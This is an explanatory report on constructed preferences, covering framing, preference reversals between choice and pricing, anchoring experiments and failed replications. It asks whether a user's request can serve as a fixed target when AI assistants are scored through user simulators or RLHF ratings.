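# Constructed preferences and whether a user's request is a fixed target for scoring an AI assistant

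## What does it mean to say that a preference is constructed?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing or answering a question about it, instead of retrieving it from memory. The idea comes from behavioral decision research, the branch of psychology and economics that studies how people actually choose. It bears on how developers test AI assistants. For example, a user might ask an assistant for "a short speech for my sister's wedding" and get back three hundred words. A tester has to grade the speech against something, but the user gave only seven words of guidance. Those words don't specify how long "short" is, whether jokes are welcome, or whether the speech should mention the year the sisters did not speak.

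The request is the seven words. The intent is what the user wants those words to bring about, even if the user hasn't fully stated or even formed it. The scoring target is what a grader compares the reply with. Nobody can look up the intent directly, so testers use a stand-in for it.

One stand-in is a hidden goal. The tester writes down what the user wants and gives it to a user simulator, a program (usually a language model) that plays the user. In *IntentRL* (2026), a method for training research assistants to ask questions, the simulator's instructions contain an "Intent List". When the assistant asks something, the simulator finds the matching item and answers as a person would. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a similar test, in which the assistant has to recover 667 hidden details across 78 tasks by asking questions. For the wedding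 speech, the list might specify a length of three minutes, a mention of the camping trip, and no mention of the groom's first marriage.

Other testers use a finished piece of work as a reference answer. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the requirements that existing stories, articles and drawings met. Another model then judged whether the assistant's final version met the most specific of those requirements. The researchers also used the simplest stand-in, a rating, and asked 75 crowdworkers to rate their satisfaction after writing with the assistant.

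Developers use people's ratings of replies both to grade assistants and to train them, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that this method assumes that each person has a preference about the reply, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling ratings from people who disagree recovers a true signal.

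Scoring an assistant against a hidden goal assumes the most about the user: that they have a want that exists before the exchange and stays the same across equivalent ways of asking and over the period that matters. A rating assumes less, because the user can form a view while reading the speech, but that view should not depend on whether the form offers stars or a choice between two drafts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that most work on aligning AI with human preferences makes the stronger assumption, treating those preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimize.

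### What a fixed ranking would look like

In this report, preferring A to B means ranking A above B, all things considered. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four meanings of the word in everyday speech. "She prefers A" can mean that she enjoys A more, that she judges A to be better, that she gives A an advantage (as when people speak of racial preferences in hiring), or that she picks A. He argues that economists should use the word for the second of these, a judgment that takes every relevant consideration into account. A user may enjoy a funny draft of a speech more but judge a tender one better for the occasion, and a grader can't tell from a thumbs-up which comparison the user made.

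Elicitation is any procedure that gets a person to express a preference. Examples include choosing, rating, writing a request, and stating a willingness to pay, which is the highest price a person says they would pay for something.

If a person has a fixed ranking of options, economists can represent it with a utility function *u*, which gives each option a number so that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. The ranking has to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The only input to *u* is the option, so a fixed ranking should satisfy three principles. It should not depend on the wording of the question, on the type of question, or on which other options are available.

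*Description invariance* is the principle that people should rank options the same way under equivalent descriptions. People violate it when they prefer ground beef described as "90% lean" to the same beef described as "10% fat". A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by switching to an equivalent description.

*Procedure invariance* is the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, compares this to weighing two objects, which come out in the same order whether they are put on opposite sides of a pan balance or weighed separately on a sliding scale. Preferences often violate this principle. When Tversky, Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two highway safety programs, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life saved. Other people saw the same information with one figure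 missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of the choices implied by their answers favored the program that saved more lives.

Different people answered the two versions in the highway study, so it shows that the methods give different results, but not that any one person is inconsistent. In experiments with gambles, many people do contradict themselves by choosing one bet and then putting a higher price on the other. This is called a preference reversal, which means that a person ranks A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked another.

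*Menu independence* is the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are offered. Suppose a shopper prefers the cheaper of two cameras. The shop then adds a third, which has the same price as the more expensive camera but fewer features, and the shopper buys the more expensive camera instead. This choice violates menu independence. The third camera is called a decoy, and the attraction effect is the rise in the share of people who choose the option that the decoy resembles.

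### How the idea arose

Economists assumed that people have a fixed ranking of options before anyone tested the idea. According to Slovic, the first formal economic theories grew out of Jeremy Bentham's and James Mill's idea that people maximize utility. These theories assumed a decision maker who knows every option and its consequences, notices even the smallest difference, and can rank everything. Early economists took utility to mean pleasure and treated preference as only a by-product of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the move away from this view to Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should study only the order in which people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no reference to the mind. John von Neumann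 and Oskar Morgenstern then showed in 1944 how to put numbers back on a ranking, still without economists having to ask how people came to have their rankings.

Psychologists took up that question late. Ward Edwards introduced them to the economic literature in a 1954 review, and two years later Herbert Simon attacked its central premise, that people maximize utility. He argued that people have bounded rationality, meaning that their powers of perception and thought are limited and they look for an option that is good enough. That made the process of deciding worth studying in its own right, and from the late 1960s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran experiments in which people's choices between gambles contradicted the prices they put on them.

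Researchers first called such preferences "labile", meaning easily changed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used the word in a 1980 chapter, reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (1988). They argued that when people do not know what they want, careful questioning can shape their answers and make a vague view look clear and coherent, contrary to the usual belief that it is a neutral tool for reading off people's values. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, date the next step to the early 1990s, when researchers began to study situations in which a preference might not exist until a task called for one. This is a stronger claim than lability, because a labile preference already exists before the task, even if it changes easily.

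Slovic's 1995 article drew this work together. He wrote that people build their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off some "master list". He limited the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so it does not imply that regular coffee drinkers construct their preference for coffee each morning. *The Construction of Preference*, a volume edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), extended the idea to law, marketing, philosophy and environmental policy.

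### The three umpires

Slovic opened his article with a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler told in 1990. Three baseball umpires discuss how they rule on pitches. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler match each umpire to a view of value. On the first view, values exist as body temperature does, and people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. On the second, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third, which Tversky and Thaler thought best fitted the evidence, people commonly construct their values in the process of being asked about them.

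Suppose a tester shows our user a funny draft and a tender draft, asks the user to choose between them, and an hour later asks for a mark out of ten for each. If the user knows the value of each draft directly, the choice and the marks will agree, apart from accidental slips. If the user perceives the values with error, the answers may disagree, but both are estimates of values that already exist. Random errors will average out as the tester repeats the questions, and the tester can correct for a steady bias, as with a thermometer known to read a degree high. If the user constructs the values while answering, the choice and the marks can disagree in a predictable direction, because each method draws attention to different features of the drafts. Repeating the questions would then make each answer more precise but would not close the gap between them.

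A biased way of measuring values also produces a gap between answers that persists when the questions are repeated. Asking twice in different ways can therefore refute the view that people know their values directly, but it cannot on its own show whether they misperceived existing values or constructed new ones. Researchers call it "overpricing" when people price a bet above what they would accept for it in a straight choice, but Slovic points out that the label does not imply that the choice was the true preference and the price the mistake. Better evidence of an existing value would be a range of unrelated methods that converged on one ranking, or a user who saw the conflict and could immediately say which answer was wrong.

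A constructed preference can still be coherent. *Values and preferences* (2011), a review of the research, notes that "constructed" can mean either that a preference changes with the context or that a person calculates it at the time of choosing. A preference calculated at the time of choosing need not change with the context. Few people remember what 17 times 24 is, but anyone who works it out correctly gets 408 every time. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people build specific preferences from more basic values. If our user cares above all about not embarrassing the bride, and applies that value consistently, they will prefer the same kind of speech however the tester asks, even though they had never thought about wedding speeches before that afternoon.

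Things go wrong when the question itself supplies some of the building material. An anchor is the plainest example: a number seen before a valuation that pulls the valuation towards itself. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring a preference to architecture rather than archaeology, and they propose a "building code" to guard against faults in the construction. The comparison only makes sense if some constructions are sounder than others. (Whether a preference that shifts with context can itself be rational is a further dispute.)

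### Noise, change, unstated wants and unformed wants

Preference construction is only one possible reason why a reply misses what the user wanted, or why a user gives two different verdicts on the same reply. People who write about AI assistants often fail to distinguish it from the other reasons.

Noise is variation in a person's answers when nothing relevant has changed. In a public dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" that the assistant answered with a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They class this as a non-attitude, a term from survey research for an answer with no opinion behind it. That seems right, since a greeting gives a person so little to prefer. But answers can also be noisy when the person has a firm preference, as when a tired user clicks four stars instead of five. Averaging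 the tired user's ratings helps to measure that preference, but the average of the three greeting ratings, about 53, doesn't measure any preference.

Changing one's mind over time differs from constructing a preference, because a ranking already exists on each date. For example, the user may want jokes in March but something gentler in June, after their grandmother dies in May. Kanwal and Tran treat the claim that preferences change and the claim that interaction creates them as separate axioms. They also cite research that blurs this distinction, in which people came to value an option more because they had chosen it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

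People can also have wants they don't state. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. Participants consistently left out nearly half of the objectives they later identified as personally relevant, and they rated the missing ones as almost as important as those they had listed. This is good evidence that requests leave out things people care about, but weaker evidence that participants already had all of those objectives, since someone who adopted an objective on seeing it would also call it relevant.

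Finally, the user may not have formed a preference yet. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user who wants help with a personal essay and asks for "maybe a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, and the user cannot say. One draft is too intimate and the next too distant, and only after several more turns does the user realize that the essay should be emotionally restrained but personally revealing. A clarifying question can draw out a preference that a user has but hasn't stated, but this user didn't have one yet when the assistant asked.

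The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an incomplete ranking uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to complete it, typically because the person lacks some knowledge or has not reflected enough. A ranking is multiply resolvable if it could be completed in several ways and nothing yet determines which. Some gaps may be irresolvable. For example, a person may never be able to say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A grader can fairly hold an assistant to an unstated want because it has one right completion. A fully unformed want has several, and the essay writer might have chosen a different tone after seeing a different pair of drafts.

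The simulated users in *DiscoverLLM* fall between these cases. Each one starts with a complete tree of wants, from broad to specific, but can state only those it has "discovered". The assistant unlocks the rest by asking about them or by producing a draft that satisfies them, and the grader has access to the whole tree from the start. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this models discovery rather than construction. Their assistant can surface only what the user is already disposed towards, whereas a real user may arrive with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what the user ends up wanting.

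## Why do people rank the same options differently when the question changes?

If procedure invariance held, a person who chose one bet over another would also put a higher price on it. Paul Slovic recounts that in experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1968, people chose between gambles and rated their attractiveness mainly by the probabilities of winning and losing, but set prices mainly by the amounts of money at stake. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore expected that if they paired a bet that had excellent odds of a small prize with one that had poor odds of a large prize, many people would choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

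College students in a laboratory did just that. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment in Las Vegas, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino. One pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each, went like this:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

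The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the safer bet it is (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips, and for the long shot it is (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips, so expected value alone gives no reason to favor either.

Each participant chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. The rate was 87% among those who had chosen the safer bet, so it must have been almost the same among those who had chosen the long shot. For this pair, knowing which bet a person chose barely helped predict which one they would price higher.

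Someone who stands by both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they price the safer bet at 9 chips and the long shot at 14, yet prefer the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 14 chips, swap it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for 9. They are now 5 chips poorer and hold no bet, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call such a person a money pump. Some participants in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first reversal experiments, published in 1971, stood by answers that make this possible.

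### Economists try to remove the reversals

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that the finding threatened the theory of choice and hoped to show that it was an artifact. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts that would have made the reversals irrelevant to economics.

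One possible explanation was that participants had behaved peculiarly because psychologists ran the earlier experiments, so economists ran the new ones. Grether and Plott added special incentives in case people had not been trying. They let participants say that they were indifferent, because an indifferent person who has to pick one bet can seem inconsistent when they aren't. They also tested for bargaining habits (a seller may ask for more than they would accept) and controlled for the order of the tasks and for participants' income. To their surprise, the reversals remained. They wrote that the result suggested that no principle of optimization lay "behind even the simplest of human choices".

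Other economists who hoped to disprove the effect ran stricter tests. In 1982 Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other, but still found a substantial proportion of reversals. In the same year Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still many. Economists finally eliminated the effect in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

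### Intransitive preferences or unequal methods?

A reversal shows that something is inconsistent, but not what. Call the high-probability bet *H* and the low-probability bet *L*, and write *C*(*H*) and *C*(*L*) for the prices a person puts on them. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is exactly as good as". A reversal is then this pair of answers:

*H* ≻ *L* and *C*(*L*) > *C*(*H*)

If procedure invariance holds, the price of a bet is the sum of money that the person finds exactly as good as the bet, so *C*(*H*) ~ *H* and *C*(*L*) ~ *L*. People also prefer more money to less. Putting all this together gives a circle:

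*C*(*H*) ~ *H* ≻ *L* ~ *C*(*L*) ≻ *C*(*H*)

Anyone who reverses must therefore have intransitive preferences, or have priced at least one bet at a sum that is not worth the same to them as the bet, or both. Intransitive preferences run in a circle even when the method of asking stays the same. If the person has mispriced a bet, pricing and choosing give different rankings.

To find out which was happening, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, had participants also choose between each bet and a predetermined sum of cash. They could then diagnose any reversal in which this sum fell between the person's two prices. Suppose the sum is 11 chips for our gambler, who chooses *H* over *L* but prices *H* at 9 chips and *L* at 14. Going by these prices, they should take *L* over 11 chips, and 11 chips over *H*. Their actual choices show whether either price conflicts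 with what they choose.

| *L* or 11 chips? | *H* or 11 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | 11 chips | Both prices agree with the choices, but the choices run in a circle (*H* ≻ *L* ≻ 11 chips ≻ *H*), so the preferences are intransitive |
| 11 chips | 11 chips | The person overpriced *L* |
| *L* | *H* | The person underpriced *H* |
| 11 chips | *H* | The person overpriced *L* and underpriced *H* |

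Participants reversed at the usual rate, between 40% and 50%. Of these reversals, 10% were intransitive and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from participants overpricing the long shot. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions in the same year with a somewhat different method.

This split matters because several economists had tried to save the idea of a single underlying preference by relaxing one of its axioms. Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, for example, gives up transitivity. A person who weighs each bet against what they might miss by not taking the other can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But under regret theory, a person's preference between two options still doesn't depend on how a researcher asks about it. Tversky and colleagues concluded that their result was incompatible with regret theory, since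 most people who reversed made transitive choices but set a price that did not match them.

### Why people overprice the long shot

People who price an attractive bet seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the chance of not winning and for what they could lose, but they usually adjust too little. In the casino pair, a person who starts from the prize has to come down 70 chips to reach the long shot's expected value, but only 3 to reach the safer bet's. If they cover 90% of the distance each time, they will price the long shot at 16 chips and the safer bet at about 9.3. The long shot's price ends up much too high and the safer bet's only slightly too high, which is the pattern that Tversky and colleagues found. The prize acts as an anchor, though unlike some anchors it is relevant to the question.

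The most likely reason people start from the prize and not the odds when pricing a bet is that a price and a prize are both amounts of money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1990 that an attribute gets more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer, a principle called *scale compatibility*. They gave two reasons. Turning a probability into a price takes extra mental work, which adds error and may reduce the probability's influence. A request for an amount of money also draws attention to the amounts in the bet.

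If that is right, reversals should become rarer when the prizes are not money. The researchers gave participants six pairs of bets, three with cash prizes and three with prizes such as a week's pass to all the movie theaters in town or dinner for two at a good restaurant. Reversals fell from 41% for the cash bets to 24% for the others. This is good support for scale compatibility, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many reversals remained without cash prizes.

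Reversals should also appear without any risk if one attribute is an amount of money. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one, and more than half of the answers were reversals. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024) describes an experiment with nearly the same result. Participants chose the smaller, sooner gain 74% of the time but bid higher on it only 31% of the time. The pattern flipped for losses, as expected if amounts weigh more in bids than in choices. People chose the smaller, sooner loss only 25% of the time but made the lower bid on it 62% of the time.

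Researchers have also tracked what people look at. In 1989 Schkade and Johnson used software that hid the odds and payoffs until a participant moved to view them, and recorded how long each stayed in view. Participants who reversed their preferences had spent a larger share of their time on payoffs when pricing than when choosing. Those who did not reverse showed little difference. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (2012), an eye-tracking experiment, likewise links reversals to changes in attention. In 66% of cases, its participants chose the safer bet both times they saw a pair, and in 61% they bid more for the long shot. They took an average of 6.9 seconds to bid and 4.3 to choose. The longer time suggests that the bids were not the more careless answers, though some of it may have been spent entering a number.

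### Why choices favor the more important attribute

Choosing, like pricing, has its own bias. In studies that Slovic published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally attractive. The options included baseball players, described by batting average and home runs, and typists, described by speed and accuracy. Later they had to choose between the options they had made equal, and they tended to pick whichever was better on the more important attribute, such as batting average for the players.

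In *matching*, a person fills in the value that would make two options equal, such as a cash price for a bet. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic generalized the 1975 result as the *prominence effect*, the claim that the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. One of their tests was the highway safety problem in the previous section, where the program that saved more lives cost $55 million. Some participants saw that figure left blank and had to fill it in. If someone wrote less than $55 million, the researchers inferred that this person would choose the cheaper program at the full price. Saving lives, the more important attribute, counted for far more in the direct choices than in these inferred ones.

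Their explanation is that choosing and matching call for different kinds of thinking. Someone choosing can pick the option that is better on the most important, or prominent, attribute, which is easy to do and easy to defend to other people. Someone matching has to decide how much of one attribute is worth how much of the other. For bets, the prominent attribute is the chance of winning, so prominence favors the safer bet when people choose, while compatibility favors the long shot when they set prices. Prominence may also explain some of the reversals that remained when the prizes were dinners and movie passes.

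How easily people can justify an option may affect how they rank it. In 1993 Irwin, Slovic, Lichtenstein and McClelland asked people to choose between cleaner air and a better computer, and to put a cash value on each. People tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their ranking between the two questions. The researchers suggested that people had nobler reasons to choose cleaner air, but already had a price in mind for a computer.

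### Judging options alone and side by side

The psychologist Christopher Hsee found that people's rankings can also depend on whether they see the options together. In one example, two people apply for a programming job. One has written many more programs in the relevant language, and the other has much better grades. People who saw both applicants offered more pay to the experienced one. Among people who saw only one applicant, those who saw the one with better grades offered more.

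Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most people know roughly what good grades are, but not how many programs a competent programmer should have written. Seeing two applicants makes the difference in experience obvious. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, describe a similar result for health care. When people judged providers one after another, easily evaluated facts such as travel distance predicted their judgments more strongly. When they judged providers together, they gave more weight to facts that are hard to evaluate alone, such as a procedure's success rate.

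Judging an option alone is not quite equivalent to judging it beside another, because the second option adds information. Some researchers therefore see the reversal in rankings as a sensible inference from the available options. A tester still has to choose one method. A user who marks a single wedding speech may give a lot of weight to its warmth, which anyone can recognize, but may not notice that the speech starts slowly until they see a brisker draft next to it. Marks and side-by-side comparisons could then favor different assistants, even if every user answered carefully.

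### Are the questions really the same?

A skeptic can object that choosing and pricing are different tasks. Someone can rationally prefer a family photograph to a painting while thinking the painting is worth more money. Perhaps people who price the long shot higher are only estimating what it would sell for.

This objection has some force for consumer goods, but Lemli and Landy argue that it has much less for moral judgments. The question of which medical program is more ethical stays the same however a researcher asks it, and lives saved have no market price. In three studies with 500 participants in total, they asked people to judge pairs of programs for cancer patients. One program in each pair gave better odds of survival and the other spared patients more suffering. Participants gave survival higher priority when they matched the programs than when they chose between them or rated them.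 They also gave it higher priority when they saw the programs together than when they saw them in sequence.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of pattern in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants. The dilemmas compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. When people rated one action at a time, they judged the direct killing to be worse. When they saw the two together, they judged the indirect killing to be worse, presumably because the difference in lives saved was then obvious. Matching also favored the direct killing more often than choice or rating did. This matching result held when the same people did both tasks, so differences between groups don't explain it. The dilemmas were invented, and the studies don't show that anyone would waver over a moral conviction they had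 held for years. But the results make it hard to attribute every reversal to confusion between liking a thing and knowing its price.

### Does it help to remember the other bet?

People choosing between two bets see both, but experimenters usually have them price the bets one at a time. Classical reversals might therefore be a case of Hsee's effect. Someone who sees a long shot alone can't compare its odds with those of a safer bet, so they may overlook how poor they are. If this explanation is right, reminding people of the other bet should bring their prices back into line with their choices.

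López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested this with pairs such as a 29/30 chance of €8 and a 10/30 chance of €24. In the baseline group, 101 people chose between the bets in a pair and priced each one in immediate succession. A second group of 93 did sums between the two tasks, which should have made them forget what they had just seen. A third group of 96 drew each bet on paper and wrote down their answers as they went along. López-Pérez and Spiegelman expected the most reversals in the second group and the fewest in the third. But the interruption made no significant difference, and the people who kept written records reversed significantly more often than the baseline group.

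The payment rule makes the result more striking. A computer picked one pair of bets and one task, and the participant then played the bet they had chosen or priced higher in that task. Only the order of the two prices affected what a participant got, so pricing a bet higher was in effect choosing it. Even so, participants in the group with written records chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher 19% of the time.

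An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which López-Pérez and Spiegelman summarize, supports the same conclusion. Its participants priced some bets alone and others with a second bet on the screen. The more they looked at the second bet, the less they asked for the long shot, but the effect was too small to measurably change the rate of reversals. In unpaid online experiments, reversals occurred mostly when people priced bets in isolation, which is some evidence against this conclusion. On balance, though, reversals between choice and price seem to come from being asked for a price rather than from not seeing the alternative.

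### Choosing and rejecting

Some findings of this kind have held up less well. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that people could both choose and reject the same option. In his best-known problem, participants imagined being on a jury deciding which of two divorced parents should have sole custody of a child. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems and a lot of work-related travel. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% of participants said Parent B, but when another group was asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also said Parent B.

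With only two parents, awarding custody to one means denying it to the other, so the two figures should add up to about 100%, but they came to 119%. Shafir explained this by another kind of compatibility, in which people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Parent B had more of both. He reported the same pattern in eight problems, which also covered vacations, ice cream, political candidates and lotteries.

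In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions in advance, then gave all eight problems in their original wording to 1,026 people online. Two problems gave results like Shafir's, two showed an effect in the opposite direction, and four showed no effect. The average effect across all eight was almost exactly zero. In the custody problem, the two figures for Parent B now added up to 102%.

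Their data better fit Wedell's 1997 proposal that people feel more need to justify choosing than rejecting, so differences between the options count for more when they choose. In one lottery problem, 85% of people chose the lottery with more good and more bad features, but only 67% kept it when they had to reject one. For the political candidates, 9% chose the one with more of both, and 29% kept that candidate when rejecting. Both times, the share was further from 50% when people chose. Mistakes could also produce this pattern, because if some people overlook the word "reject" and pick their favorite, the shares from the rejecting task will move towards 50%.

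Shafir stood by his finding and argued that the materials had become dated. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, asked people how good or bad each attribute in the custody problem was for a parent to have. Several that had been neutral three decades earlier, such as average working hours, now seemed quite positive, so Parent A was no longer a bland alternative. Shafir and Cheek wrote two new versions to restore the original balance and tested them on 552 and 564 people. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the parent with more strengths and weaknesses and 57% denied it to that parent, a total of 128%. The total in the second was 119%.

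That is decent evidence that people can still rank options differently when choosing than when rejecting, since the researchers measured the attributes before running the new problems and registered both studies in advance. But it also means that the effect depends on a careful balance of good and bad features, so it predicts people's answers much less dependably than the reversals between choice and price do. Changing attitudes don't explain all the failures to replicate. That explanation fits the two problems that did replicate, because both used lotteries and a one-in-ten chance means the same thing now as it did in 1993. However, a third problem also used lotteries, and its result went in the opposite direction.

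## Can an arbitrary number decide what something is worth to a person?

When people overprice a long shot, the prize pulls their price upwards, but the prize is relevant to what the bet is worth. A harder test uses a number unrelated to the thing for sale. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used the last two digits of people's social security numbers.

The participants were 55 students at the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's business school. They saw six products with an average retail price of about $70 and heard a short description of each, but no price. Each student turned their two digits into dollars, so that a number ending in 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product for that sum. Then they wrote down the most they would pay for it.

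The answers could lead to a real purchase. A random device decided whether a student's first or second answer counted. If the second counted, the experimenters drew a price at random, and the student bought the product at that price if their stated maximum was higher. The stated maximum affected whether a student bought the product but not what they paid, so nobody gained by misstating it.

The researchers then divided the students into fifths by their digits. These are the average maximum prices for five of the products:

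| Two-digit number | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 | $9.55 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 | $10.64 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 | $12.45 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 | $13.27 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 | $20.64 |

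Students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest, $16. The first group would pay more for the trackball than the second group would for the keyboard. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination *coherent arbitrariness* because the general level of a person's prices is arbitrary but the differences between them are sensible.

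### How the first answer constrains the rest

Their explanation is that people have a range of acceptable prices in mind rather than an exact figure. People accept a price below the range, reject one above it, and could go either way on one inside it.

Suppose a buyer's social security number ends in 25, and she could set her maximum price anywhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges. If, for whatever reason, she agrees to buy the average wine for $25, she will also agree to buy the rare wine at that price, because it must be worth more to her. When she names her maximum prices, both must then be at least $25, and the rare wine's must be higher. That leaves only $25 to $30 for the average wine. If she had refused it at $25, the range would have been $5 to $25.

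Anyone who saw only her later answers would think she had settled tastes. Her choices would be transitive, but so would those of anyone who remembered their earlier choices and avoided contradicting them, however they had made the first one. Economists usually test theories of demand by how people respond to change, such as whether they buy less when a price rises. Buyers with an arbitrary starting point can pass that test. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who picked at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good as its price rose.

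### Pricing a noise

The students might not have known enough about the products, so in later experiments Ariely and colleagues had people price something they had just experienced. At MIT, 132 people, nearly all of them students, listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would do so for 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and did this three times.

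On average, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer sounds. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, even though both groups kept facing the same sounds and the same distribution of random prices.

Bidding against other people didn't remove the effect of the arbitrary number either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight people bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Bids moved closer together within each group, but the 10-cent groups and the $1 groups stayed far apart. Seeing other people's bids does little to correct the effect when those people started from the same number.

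Perhaps people took the number as a hint about what the sound was worth. If so, several hints should count equally, whatever their order. To test this, Ariely and colleagues had 44 students price three different but similarly unpleasant sounds. Half considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, one before pricing each sound, and the other half considered the same payments in reverse order. The first payment affected the price of the third sound more than the most recent payment did. Students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63.

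In the experiment's yes-or-no answers, 55% of students accepted 10 cents for the first sound and 73% accepted 90 cents, a difference small enough to be chance. By the third sound, 41% accepted 10 cents and 82% accepted 90. With only about 22 students in each group, I would not rely on the exact figures, but they fit the idea that people started with little sense of a price and formed one by answering.

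### Attempts to repeat the result

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, which used a laboratory at UCLA and computer-generated numbers. In the original study, the correlation between the number and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). When 78 UCLA students named buying prices, the correlations were all close to zero. In an experiment on selling prices, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was statistically significant. For simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, there was no effect. Fudenberg and colleagues still concluded that anchoring was real but small, because sellers with the highest numbers asked for more than those with the lowest for every product.

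The noise experiment led to a sharper dispute. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated it with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for 29% more than the 10-cent group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the original experiment, the gap was 50%. They argued that a single significant result for a surprising hypothesis is weaker evidence than it looks, and that a few independent replications add a great deal. If 10 out of 100 surprising hypotheses are true, and researchers detect 80% of the true ones but also get a false positive from 5% of the others, they will announce 8 true effects and between 4 and 5 false ones.

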